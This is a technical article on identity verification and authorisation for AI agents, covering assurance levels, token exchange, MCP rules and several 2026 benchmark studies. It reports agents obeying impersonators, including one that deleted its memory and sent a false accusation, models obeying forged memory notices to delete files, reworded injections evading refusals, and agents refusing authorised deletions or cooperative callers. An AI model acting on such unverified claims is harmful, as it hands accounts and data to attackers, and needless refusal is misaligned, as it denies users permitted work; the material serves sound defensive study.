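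Location is also an unreliable way to verify a user. Meta's recovery process gave weight to familiar devices and places, and the attackers used a VPN to fake the place. A familiar location is therefore a poor reason to relax checks, although it still makes sense to ask for more proof when the location is unusual.

### The anonymous role and levels of assurance

Until a caller meets both conditions, the agent should run in an anonymous role, meant for people the service has not identified. In the accounting service, the agent could answer an anonymous caller's questions from the public help pages and let the caller start a verification. It could not open an invoice for that caller or confirm that someone has an account.

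The anonymous role needs its own credential. If the host attaches a clerk's credential and only instructs the model not to use it yet, the agent already has the clerk's access. A caller who claims to be an administrator, however urgently, stays in the anonymous role until verification succeeds.

Developers then decide what each level of assurance unlocks. A level of assurance is a measure of how strongly the service has confirmed the caller's identity. The accounting service might use four:

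| Level | What the service has confirmed | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Answer from public help pages and start a verification |
| 1 | The caller entered a code sent to a channel on file | Also let the caller set a new password |
| 2 | The caller signed in with a password and a second factor | Also do the everyday work of the caller's role |
| 3 | The caller has just repeated the second factor for this particular action | Also change a recovery address, change a supplier's bank details or delete records |

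If $U_\ell$ is the set of actions that level $\ell$ unlocks, the agent's authority becomes

$$A = E_{caller} \cap C_{agent} \cap U_\ell$$

with the anonymous role's permissions standing in for $E_{caller}$ at level 0. A higher level does not give anyone new rights. A clerk at level 3 still can't change a supplier's bank details, and neither can an administrator at level 1. In the ServiceNow case, an email address with no proof of control would have left the caller at level 0, whoever's address it was.

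Level 3 exists because a sign-in becomes weaker evidence of identity over time. An administrator who signed in at nine may have left the computer unlocked by eleven, and an injected instruction can arrive at any time in between. Immediately before an action that is hard to undo, the service should verify the administrator again through a separate channel. The prompt on the administrator's phone should describe the change, for example "Pay Harlow Supplies into the account ending 4417", and a program outside the model should write that description from the pending tool call. An administrator who sees only "Approve this request?" may approve an attacker's change along with their own.

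### How Salesforce gates an agent's actions

Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building customer-service agents, supports much of this arrangement. Salesforce's *Learn About Authentication for Topics and Actions* tells administrators to separate public actions from private ones and decide which require verification. In its example, the fictional shoe company Cloud Kicks lets its agent discuss a support case only after the customer enters a code sent by email.

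Salesforce's *Add Variables and Filters to Topics and Actions* explains that the code is valid for five minutes and that a verification step checks the username or email address against Salesforce's own user and contact records. Meta's system left out that lookup. Verification produces a yes-or-no result and the verified customer's contact ID, according to Martin's *Code reviews rule*, a page written for Gearset's Salesforce development tools. Developers store both as variables, and a filter blocks sensitive actions until the yes-or-no variable is true. Salesforce (2025) also describes passing the stored contact ID to the booking action so that the agent can book only for the verified customer.

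The stored contact ID prevents an attack that the yes-or-no result alone would not stop. Suppose a customer verifies their own identity and then asks the agent to move somebody else's booking. The yes-or-no variable is true, so an action that accepted any contact ID from the model would go ahead. When code supplies the stored ID, the model cannot name another customer. Developers can easily forget to store these outputs, which leaves later steps with nothing to check. Gearset's rule warns them about this.

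Code must set the verified variable, and the model must never be able to change it. If the model can call a tool that marks the caller as verified, or if the host searches the model's replies for a sentence like "Thank you, I've confirmed your identity", anyone who persuades the model passes the check. The model can safely request a verification and read the result. Salesforce's newer Agent Script language separates fixed logic from prompts, which helps keep this decision in code. The language can also hide a tool from the model until the verified variable is true, as Atrium's *Unlocking Deterministic AI* describes.

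Hiding a tool does not protect the service behind it. An outsider could run ServiceNow's record-managing agent even where the customer had not deployed it. Android Authority reported that after Meta announced its fix, Telegram users claimed the company had removed only the button that opened the chat and left the underlying interface reachable. Meta, however, wrote in its notice that it had removed the vulnerable code path the day it discovered the problem. Either way, the service that changes the password should check the caller's level itself and refuse a call that arrives by an unexpected route.

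The Cloud Kicks example also shows how hard it is to decide which actions should require verification. Customers must verify their identity before they hear about a support case but can cancel an order without verifying, according to Salesforce's *Test With and Without Authentication*. A stranger who obtained an order number might then be able to cancel someone else's order. A better approach is to consider what a stranger could do with each action and to protect changes as carefully as private information.

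ServiceNow now offers similar controls. Customers can choose which types of request need verification and can also connect an outside identity provider, according to its *Identity verification for Virtual Agent*.

### A password reset from start to finish

Suppose the Alder Foods clerk has forgotten the accounting service's password and opens the assistant from the sign-in page.

1. The host starts a session in the anonymous role at level 0. The model receives two tools, one that searches the help pages and one called `start_recovery`.
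2. The clerk types a username and adds, "Please send the link to my new address." The model calls `start_recovery` with the username. The tool has no field for an email address, so the model cannot pass on the new one even if the clerk's story is convincing.
3. The recovery service looks up the account and sends a six-digit code to the address on file. It gives the host the same reply whether or not the account exists, "If we found an account, we have sent a code", so a stranger can't use the assistant to find out who works at Alder Foods.
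4. The clerk enters the code in a form beside the chat. The form sends it straight to the recovery service, and the model never handles it.
5. The recovery service checks the code and records in the session that this caller has reached level 1 for this one account. The host tells the model that verification succeeded, so that it can explain what happens next.
6. The clerk chooses a new password in another form. Before saving it, the recovery service checks that the code was recent, that the session is the one that requested it and that nobody has changed the address on file in the meantime.
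7. The service saves the password, signs the account out everywhere and sends a notice to every channel on file, with a way to report a reset the owner did not request.
8. The clerk signs in normally with the new password and the existing second factor. The host starts a new session at level 2 with the clerk's role at Alder Foods.

The recovery session never gains access to invoices. An attacker who got through step 5 would have a new password but would still need the second factor to open the company's invoices. The recovery session must therefore not be able to turn off the second factor.

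The code in step 3 also needs a limit on guesses. With five attempts at a six-digit code, an attacker has a chance of 5 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. But an attacker who can request 200 fresh codes a day gets 1,000 guesses a day. Over a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{365} \approx 31\%$$

If the service allows each account only five codes a day, the yearly chance falls to about 0.9%. The cap also lets an attacker use up the day's codes and delay the real owner, so a service might allow extra attempts from a device the owner has used before.

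### When the user has lost the channel on file

If the clerk's old mailbox no longer exists, the clerk may still have another channel registered earlier, such as a phone number, printed recovery codes or a tablet that is still signed in. Any of these satisfies both conditions, so the reset can continue from step 3. Services can prevent many lockouts by asking every user to register a second channel while signed in.

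If the clerk has none of these, the agent should stop trying to identify the clerk and pass the problem to someone who can. In a service for organisations, that is usually the tenant's administrator. The agent files a request, and an administrator at Alder Foods sees it after signing in at level 3. The administrator contacts the clerk in person or through the company directory and replaces the address on file. The administrator should not use a phone number from the request, because an unverified caller supplied it. Once the new address is on file, the clerk starts again at step 1.

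Consumer services such as Instagram have no administrator who knows the user, so they must rely on weaker evidence of identity. One example is the optional selfie video that Meta has offered, described in Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, reported that attackers got past Meta's automated identity check by feeding the victim's public photos to an AI video generator.

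A weak check can cause steady losses when a service handles many requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 such requests a month, 500 of them from impostors, and its check accepts 95% of owners and 2% of impostors. Each month, the service turns away 475 real owners and hands over 10 accounts to impostors. If the impostors' method then spreads on Telegram and their requests rise to 5,000 a month, the service hands over 100 accounts a month with the same check.

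A waiting period gives the owner a chance to object to an account recovery. The service announces the request on every channel on file, waits perhaps a week and cancels the recovery if anyone with access to one of those channels refuses it. An owner who has lost access to all of them still gets the account back after the wait. The delay does little to protect abandoned accounts, whose owners may not read the warning. The Obama White House account, which hackers defaced that weekend, had posted nothing since 2017. Meta disputes that the attackers used the assistant to take it, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

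Sending the case to human staff helps only if they have better evidence than the chat provides. Attackers often talk support staff into adding an address without verifying the caller, so The Next Web was probably too generous in arguing that a human agent would have checked first. Staff can weigh documents and call a known number. They also give victims a way to appeal, which Instagram users lacked, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. But the recovery service should hold staff to the same rule as the agent, so that one employee cannot send a reset link to an unregistered address without a second employee's approval.

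Some owners will fail every check, and the service will have to refuse them. If the agent makes an exception for an owner with a moving story, it will also make one for an impostor who tells the same story. Developers should decide in advance how many honest owners they are willing to turn away, and set the rule in the recovery service. The agent can then explain the refusal and how to appeal, but cannot reverse the decision.

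## What models do with identity claims they cannot check

Many developers leave the identity check to the model. They list in its prompt the details a caller must give, and the model has to ask for them, compare them with the records and turn away anyone who gets them wrong. In experiments from 2026, most models rejected a bare claim of authority, such as a caller saying they manage the branch. But the same model could accept or reject a claim depending on where it appeared and how the attacker worded it.

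### Authentication by prompt rule

Customer-service benchmarks made rules written into prompts familiar. In τ-bench (2024), a tool-using agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Several later benchmarks use the same format. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) applies it to a bank. The bank's policy requires the customer to give any two of four details correctly: date of birth, email address, phone number and home address.

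To apply such a rule, the model has to open the customer's record before confirming who is asking. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes one model's reasoning during this check. The model counts the customer's email and billing address as matches, finds no phone number on record to compare with the one the customer gave, and concludes that two matches are enough. By then it has also read the customer's internal risk rating, watchlist status and staff notes, and it has to rely on its own judgment to keep them out of the reply.

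*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) keeps the bank from τ-Knowledge but replaces its honest simulated customers with fraudsters. Four models handled between 49.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 64.5% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of 107 attacks safely. Together they stopped 24 of 36 attempts at account takeover and 27 of 36 attempts that relied on false authority, urgency or sympathy, but only 20 of 36 attempts that used stolen personal details. Callers with stolen details can pass the basic identity check, so the model must recognise that some actions need stronger proof. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the relevant policies among the bank's 698 documents instead of receiving them, its overall score fell to 51.0%.

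These figures are rough. Each attack ran once, and a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both played the fraudster and graded the transcripts. The grading didn't separately check what had changed in the database, so it could have missed an unsafe action. The four defenders did not include the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, tested a similar rule over the phone. Eleven voice agents each took 300 calls as a card-support representative at a fictional bank. A caller had to give a card's last four digits, their name and either the address or the phone number on file, and the agent could reveal nothing until the details matched. Each of these tactics came up in 33 calls:

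| What the caller did | Calls handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Used a branch manager's supposed authority to skip the check | 33 |
| Applied pressure as a supposed bank employee | 32 |
| Claimed to have passed verification already | 29 |
| Asked which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Failed verification repeatedly | 11 |
| Fished for the name or address on file | 11 |

The agents were good at refusing to act but poor at keeping information private. Some correctly declined a request but then told the unverified caller which detail had failed to match.

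An agent that reveals whether each identity detail is right helps a fraudster guess them. Suppose the fraudster needs two details and has 20 plausible values for each. Without feedback, there are 20 × 20 = 400 combinations to try. With feedback, the fraudster can work through both lists at once and needs at most 20 attempts. A lock after three failures limits the chance of success to 3/400, or 0.75%, without feedback and (3/20)², or 2.25%, with it.

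In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a tool, rather than the model, checks the identity of callers to a utility's billing line. The caller gives an account number, a full name and one more detail, such as a postcode. The tool reports only whether everything matches and how many attempts remain, and it locks after three failures. The account tools refuse every request until the check succeeds, and then work only on the verified account. The model never receives information about which detail was wrong, so it can't leak it, although it can still invent an answer. Even when all the details match, they are weak evidence of the caller's identity.

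Developers who keep the check in the prompt can write stricter rules, but attackers adapt to them. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, used language models to improve an attacking agent's instructions and a defending agent's rules in turn. Their leak score runs from 0%, if nothing leaks, to 100%, if everything leaks in the defender's first action. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, new attacks that impersonated people and forged their consent raised the score from 3.4% to 76.0%. Strict identity rules cut it to 2.5%, a second round of attacks raised it to 42.2%, and another set of rules cut it to 7.1%. When the larger GPT-4.1 defended, the second round raised the score only from 0.0% to 6.8%. Both models are old now, so the exact scores matter less than the cycle of attack and repair.

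### The same impostor in a new channel

An agent that refuses an impostor once may not recognise the same impostor later. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging channels, stored memory and tools. One of them, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5 and took instructions from its owner, Chris, through the chat service Discord.

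A researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash refused again. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, so Ash could identify this "Chris" as the person it had just refused.

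Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". The user ID was still the researcher's, but Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, so it had nothing to compare the ID with. It accepted the name and tone as proof of ownership. On the researcher's instructions, Ash began a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

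This single case doesn't establish a failure rate, and several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed. But after one researcher found a method that worked, another used it to pose as Chris and had Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's system instructions, so that the model can check it in any channel. This would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison every time, and OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files. It is safer for the host program to compare the sender's ID with the owner's stored ID before the model sees the message, and to withhold the owner's tools if the IDs differ. The host should also count failed attempts by account, because a counter kept in the conversation resets when the attacker opens a new one.

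### A test the model writes and grades

Ash accepted the claim in the private channel without questioning it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) studied what happens after a model does question a claim. In the paper's script, the user says they helped develop the model and asks whether it can verify this from the conversation alone. When the model says it can't, the user asks for ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, answers them with material prepared in advance from public documentation and technical explanations, and then asks for a verdict.

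All five models that Abbas and Xu tested first rejected the user's unsupported identity claim. Claude then refused to write a test because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote one but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote questions, graded the answers and declared the user verified. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer. Three of the five models failed, but five models tested with one script are too few to estimate a failure rate.

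The verdict gave the user a new status but no extra access. Qwen and Mistral answered as much when asked. Llama claimed to see its own hidden settings, but it still refused to provide server names, passwords for other services or similar secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models were tested in ordinary chats, without access to a customer database or account tools.

A model's verdict on an identity claim becomes dangerous if other software relies on it. A host that summarises conversations might save "role: developer, status: verified" in the agent's memory, and a later session could treat that as fact. Abbas and Xu recommend storing each role with details of who confirmed it, how strong the confirmation was and when it expires, in fields that text from the model cannot change.

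*Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs* (Kulkarni and Tawade, 2026) calls the general problem the authorisation verification gap. As Abbas and Xu summarise it, models can change their behaviour in response to claims of identity or permission that they cannot check against any outside source.

### False authority stored in memory

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may not need to talk to the agent. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) placed a forged notice in the memory of file-management agents. The notice claimed official authority and ordered the agent to delete a working directory, while a second record told it to preserve the files. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong tested 46 models from six vendors, with at least 150 trials for each model measured.

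When the order came with a claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the delete command in every trial. Without that claim, the same order succeeded in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials respectively. Anthropic's models never complied in more than 2,400 trials. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same vendor.

GPT-4.1-mini also ran six of the eleven phone agents in VAmoS Bench, which turned away the caller who claimed to be a branch manager on every call. How a model handles callers' claims is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a claim in its own memory.

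A score of zero can also depend on the notice's wording. GPT-5.5 never obeyed the original notice but obeyed versions rewritten without the usual authority keywords in 80–100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 69.3% of trials when Leong blended the instruction into its surroundings. In a separate test, ten models found a casual note from a colleague that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. Each model carried out the deletion in at least 71 of 150 trials, and at least one did so in all 150. Six of them, including two Claude models, complied more often than they did with a forged notice. Nothing in that test prohibited the deletion, so the models broke no rule. Still, they seem to have reacted to suspicious language more than they checked whether the sender had the authority to give the order.

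Telling the model to examine the record first produced inconsistent results. Without such an instruction, GPT-4.1-mini issued the delete command in all 150 trials. An instruction to check for signs of forgery reduced this to 6. With a longer instruction, which ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it issued the command in all 150 trials again.

Even the average failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Leong tried 50 wordings on 29 models and originally counted only commands that named the protected directory, which gave 1.21%. But many models had tried to delete the folder that contained it. Counting those commands gives 12.9%, and counting every delete command gives 20.2%. In the October revision, Leong reports all three figures and warns readers not to rely on the headline results of the August version. The 12.9% figure is the most useful for a service,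 because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it.

Leong then moved the checks out of the model and into two programs. One rejected any memory record without a valid signature, and the other limited each deletion to the files that a signed token covered. The first program stopped all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before they reached the model. The second blocked all 83 attempts by agents to delete a file outside a token's scope. These checks follow fixed rules, so the results show only that the code worked as designed, and an attacker might still find a flaw in it.

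The checks did not stop misuse by someone with a valid token, who got the agent to delete files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. Enforcement outside the model verified who had written a record and restricted which files the agent could act on, but it could not check whether anyone wanted a permitted deletion.

### Genuine labels can mislead too

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether proving that identities are genuine prevents the harm that false ones can cause. In the test, a lead agent delegated work to one of four subagents, each with a label describing the model behind it. One subagent had a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instruction, and the other three served the user.

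When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing which subagents came from the lead agent's own model family, the share of tasks in which the lead agent obtained the risky subagent's answer rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. They then added proof that the labels were genuine and ran the lead agent on Minimax-M3 in three host programs. The score for harm left at the end of the task rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode, from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and from 16.7 to 16.9 in OpenClaw, where the change is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the proof, which made the label more credible but left the subagent's advice just as risky.

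The labels described subagents, not users, and only one model was tested, so the result is not an argument against verifying users. It does suggest that the host should use a verified identity to set the agent's permissions, not just add it to the prompt as a reason for trust. Those permissions would also apply to a specialist agent that never checks who the requester is.

### What a low failure rate is worth

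Developers who prefer prompt rules can point to good evidence that newer models reject nearly all false claims. Leong also tested 15 models on 50 new wordings, with a system prompt that gave read-only access and prohibited deletion. The agents issued the delete command in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and twelve of the models never issued it.

A service runs on a particular model, so its risk depends on that model's failure rate rather than the average across all fifteen. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 24% of its trials and accounted for 120 of the 132 failures. Its failures were concentrated in certain wordings, and 12 of the 50 worked at least half the time. Attackers share methods that work, as they did with Meta's assistant, so a service should expect to face the most effective known wording rather than a typical one.

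A perfect test score also doesn't rule out failures. If a model fails none of $n$ independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 2,400 trials, that is 0.125%. A service that received 20,000 false claims a month could then lose up to 25 accounts a month, even if every attacker used the wording from the test. At a failure rate of 1.76%, it would lose 352. Those rates are too high for a tool that resets passwords, though they might be tolerable for one that suggests recipes.

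Refusing more people can also mean refusing authorised users. Tests that contain only attacks don't measure this, so a model that refused everyone would look perfectly secure. In Leong's trials on eight models, agents carried out only 320 of 400 authorised deletions when the input ended with a tool result, and 373 of 400 when it ended with a message from the user. Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of its 50 authorised deletions when the input ended with a tool result, so its score of zero on the attacks in that condition doesn't show whether it could detect them.

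The phone agents showed a similar tension. The two Gemini agents did best on calls from manipulative callers, at 84.4% each, but completed only about 60% of simple calls from cooperative ones. OpenAI's larger voice model completed 81.1% of the simple calls and 69.8% of the manipulative ones. Some of the failures on simple calls had causes other than excessive caution, but a service that chose an agent by its attack results alone would have picked one that failed about four in ten cooperative callers. As a control, *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a legitimate customer who completes verification and should get the refund, alongside callers who demand an urgent refund or claim a manager's approval.

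Developers can estimate whether a stricter prompt is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the share of requests that come from impostors, $\Delta a$ the fall in the share of impostors the agent accepts, and $\Delta r$ the rise in the share of honest users it refuses. If a takeover costs $L$ and a wrongful refusal costs $K$, the stricter prompt pays for itself when

$$q\,\Delta a\,L > (1-q)\,\Delta r\,K$$

Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a month and 1% come from impostors. A stricter prompt lowers the share of impostors accepted from 2% to 1% but raises the share of honest users refused from 3% to 6%. Each month, it prevents 10 takeovers and turns away 2,970 more honest users, or 297 for each takeover prevented. If each refusal leads to a $5 support call, the change is worthwhile only if a takeover costs more than $1,485. A bank might accept that tradeoff, but a shop protecting loyalty points probably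 would not.

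## Passing the user's identity and limits to each service

When the accounting service verifies the clerk in ordinary code, only the program that ran the check has the result. The invoice service, its database and any outside app the agent uses must each identify the caller from better evidence than the agent's claim.

A service usually checks the user's identity and limits using a signed token. An authorisation server, which signs users in and issues credentials, writes named values called claims into the token and adds a digital signature. A service with the server's public key can detect a forged or altered claim. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT).

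AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* compares three designs for TravelBot, an example booking assistant with two tenants, Acme and Globex. In the first, the agent signs in as itself and puts the user's name in a request header. Every booking service must accept whatever name it receives, so an attacker who compromises the agent can act as any user of either tenant. In the second, the agent forwards the user's own token to every service. In the third, a program outside the model exchanges the user's token for a new one made for a single service. AWS recommends the third design and sells a product that performs the exchange, but the reasons for using this design apply on any platform.

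### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues; internet standard RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets some or all of the clerk's rights, and the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the clerk. The crudest way to impersonate the clerk is to replay the clerk's own token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk.

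The authorisation server can restrict an impersonation token to certain operations, a short time or a single use, so the agent can have as little access as it would under delegation. But the invoice service can't distinguish the agent from the clerk, so it can't enforce the agent's limits itself, block a runaway agent without also locking out the clerk, or record which of them opened a file.

An agent that calls services under its own name alone causes the opposite problem, because its calls don't identify the user. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer at Uber who asks an agent to deal with a system alert. A second agent finds that the alert is misconfigured, and a third proposes a change to its threshold. The proposed change carries only the third agent's name, so nobody can trace it to the engineer.

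*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys.

### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the Alder Foods clerk has signed in and asks the assistant for overdue invoices.

1. The authorisation server has already issued a token for the clerk, addressed to the assistant's host program. The host checks its signature, issuer, expiry and addressee.
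2. The model writes a call to `search_invoices`. It sees no token at any point.
3. The host sends the authorisation server an exchange request. The request contains the clerk's token as the `subject_token` and the agent's own credential as the `actor_token`. It also names the service the host wants to call and the scope, meaning the kind of access it wants.
4. The host authenticates itself in the same request. Without this step, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who stole the clerk's token could exchange it for others.
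5. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` claim that identifies the permitted agent.
6. The server issues a new token. The host attaches it to the call, and the invoice service checks it before running the query.

The new token's claims might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "accounting-login",
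  "sub": "clerk-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "tenant": "alder-foods",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The last two values are times in seconds, and they make the token valid for five minutes. Each claim prevents a different misuse, provided the invoice service checks it.

| Claim | What it prevents |
|---|---|
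| `iss` (issuer), with the signature | An attacker making up a token or altering a real one |
| `sub` (subject) | The query running with the agent's rights instead of the clerk's |
| `act` (actor) | The agent's actions appearing in the log as the clerk's own |
| `aud` (audience) | Anyone using the token at the payroll service |
| `scope` | The agent changing an invoice when it only needed to read one |
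| `tenant` | A bookkeeper's rights at the bakery applying to Alder Foods |
| `exp` (expiry) | A thief using the token tomorrow |

The standard defines the `act` claim. The accounting service adds its own `tenant` claim so that later checks don't have to get the tenant from the model.

The invoice service uses `sub` and `tenant` to look up the clerk's current role, because this token does not list the clerk's permissions. The `scope` field limits what the agent can do. The call succeeds only if both the role and the scope allow it, so the service enforces $E_{caller} \cap C_{agent}$ even if the clerk has never used it directly.

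A host can weaken these limits by requesting one token for several services, because every scope in the token then applies at every service. If the host requests `read` and `write` for both invoices and payroll, it can write to payroll even if it only needs to write to invoices. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Why each token should work at only one service

In the TravelBot example, if someone presents Acme's token to Globex's booking service, the gateway in front of that service finds the wrong audience claim and returns an error before any booking code runs. The token's signature stops an attacker from editing the audience, but the gateway still has to compare it with the expected value, so AWS's description of this boundary as cryptographic is imprecise.

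The same check limits the damage from a compromised tool server. Suppose the assistant uses six tool servers, one of which only converts currencies, and all six accept the same token. An attacker who takes over the currency converter can collect the clerk's token and use it to read invoices. If each server has its own token, the stolen token works only at the currency converter.

Some tool servers forward the token they receive to the service they call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough and gives several reasons to avoid it. Callers may escape rate limits and other controls that depend on the token's audience. The called service may log the request under the wrong identity. And if a tool server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data.

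AWS accepts that a single-tenant agent can forward the user's token to a service if the token's audience already matches that service. This is reasonable for a small internal tool, but it stops being safe once the agent uses a second service or serves a second tenant.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, requires the client (the part of the host that talks to tool servers) to identify the intended server both when it asks for authorisation and when it requests a token. The server must reject any token issued for use elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server calling another service must use a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

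These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that run as local programs are meant to take credentials, often a fixed key, from their environment rather than follow these rules. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token, but the authorisation server may not support this feature, so the token may not be restricted to that server.

The text also leaves open how a tool server should obtain a token that represents the user at the next service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 OpenID Foundation report, noted that developers often wrote custom implementations for this step. A tool server could check the clerk's token correctly and then call the invoice service with a token for a platform service account. This would comply with the ban on forwarding, but the invoice service would receive no information about the clerk's limits.

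MCP servers can also fail to link later calls to the right user. The protocol keeps no sessions, so a server that needs to continue a task across calls gives the client a handle, such as a workflow number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The security guidance prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle with the user ID from the verified token, so that another user who guesses the handle can't use it.

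*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. For example, clients must check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response identifies one. This makes it harder for a malicious authorisation server to trick a client into sending it another server's credentials.

### Signed proof or an unverified string

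Cloud platforms now sell services that handle these tokens for agents. On AWS and Alibaba Cloud, these services may identify the user from a signed token or from a string that the developer's application supplies.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, accepts a user's identity as either a signed token or a plain user ID. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* explains that AgentCore validates the token's issuer, signature and expiry, which proves the user's identity cryptographically. If the application instead puts a user ID in a request header, AgentCore does not check that ID against any user's sign-in.

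The application that sends the header still has to authenticate. By default, AgentCore verifies a signature made with the application's own AWS identity. The signature proves which application sent the user ID, but not that the ID is the right one. If the application copies the ID from a field in the browser's request, any signed-in user can change that field to a colleague's ID.

Later safeguards don't catch a wrong user ID in the header. AgentCore stores credentials for outside apps, and AWS says only the agent and user who obtained them can access them. But if the header wrongly contains an administrator's ID, the store works as designed and returns the administrator's credentials. ServiceNow's account linking failed in much the same way because it treated an email address as proof of the sender's identity.

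AWS tells customers with an identity provider to use signed tokens in production. It intends the header for development and for organisations that manage their own user IDs. Those organisations should take the ID from the authenticated session, restrict which programs may send the header, and log the sending program alongside each user ID.

Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* offers nearly the same choice, even down to the names of the operations.

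| Evidence about the user | AWS | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token from an identity provider | Validates it and recommends it for production | Validates it and rates this method the most secure |
| User ID string from the application | Accepts it without verifying it | Accepts it as a declared identity |
| None, because the agent acts for itself | Issues a token for the agent alone | Issues a token for the agent alone |

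A reviewer therefore has to check which operation the developer's code calls and, if there is a string, where it comes from. A customer can't settle the question by choosing a platform.

The token that leaves the platform can also differ in whether it identifies the agent. AgentCore's exchange feature became generally available in April 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes the resulting token as carrying both the user's and the agent's identities. But in AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the example connection to Salesforce sets the actor token to "None". Under RFC 8693, an exchange without an actor token can only produce impersonation. Salesforce still applies the employee's permissions, so the agent can reach only the data the employee can, but Salesforce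 may not record in its logs that an agent made the call.

In the TravelBot example, the identity company Okta issues the tokens and records the actor in its own claim, `cid`, which identifies the AgentCore client that performed the exchange. If several agents share that client, the claim can't distinguish between them. Microsoft's Entra ID uses a different request format, based on another standard (RFC 7523). Developers who combine logs from several providers have to translate the fields before they can tell who did what.

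### From sign-in to the last record

AWS's Salesforce example is part of a larger one in which sales and finance staff share an agent. It shows how far a user's verified identity can be passed from one service to the next, and where that can stop.

When an employee signs in, the identity provider writes the employee's department into a signed token. The host passes that token to an AWS service, which checks its signature, issuer, audience and expiry, then returns database credentials that are labelled with the department and last 900 seconds. The access policy permits access only to records filed under the same department. The agent's own role can't open the database, so an injected instruction in a sales employee's session can't reach finance records through that role.

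This setup also fails safely. If an administrator forgets to grant the permission that allows department labels, the credentials have no label and the policy denies every query.

For document search, by contrast, the agent's code reads the department from the token and adds a filter to each search. AWS's access policies can't check the filter, so a bug or a manipulated agent could leave it out. Because the search service doesn't itself enforce the user's limits, AWS suggests a separate document store for each department where stricter isolation matters.

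### Scopes that cannot express a role

A scope such as `invoices:write` does not specify which company's invoices the agent may change. Developers could create a scope for every combination of role and tenant, but a service with 3,000 tenants and four roles would need 12,000 scopes. The US National Security Agency, quoted by IntuitionLabs, said in May 2026 that MCP did not support exchanging role-based access information.

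TravelBot's developers also found that a token's scopes can exceed the user's permissions. Acme has a read-only group and a full-access group. Giving each group different scopes works when a user signs in through a browser, because Okta checks the user's groups. During a token exchange, Okta treats the request as communication between two programs and skips that check, so Alice, a read-only user, received a token with both `booking/read` and `booking/write`.

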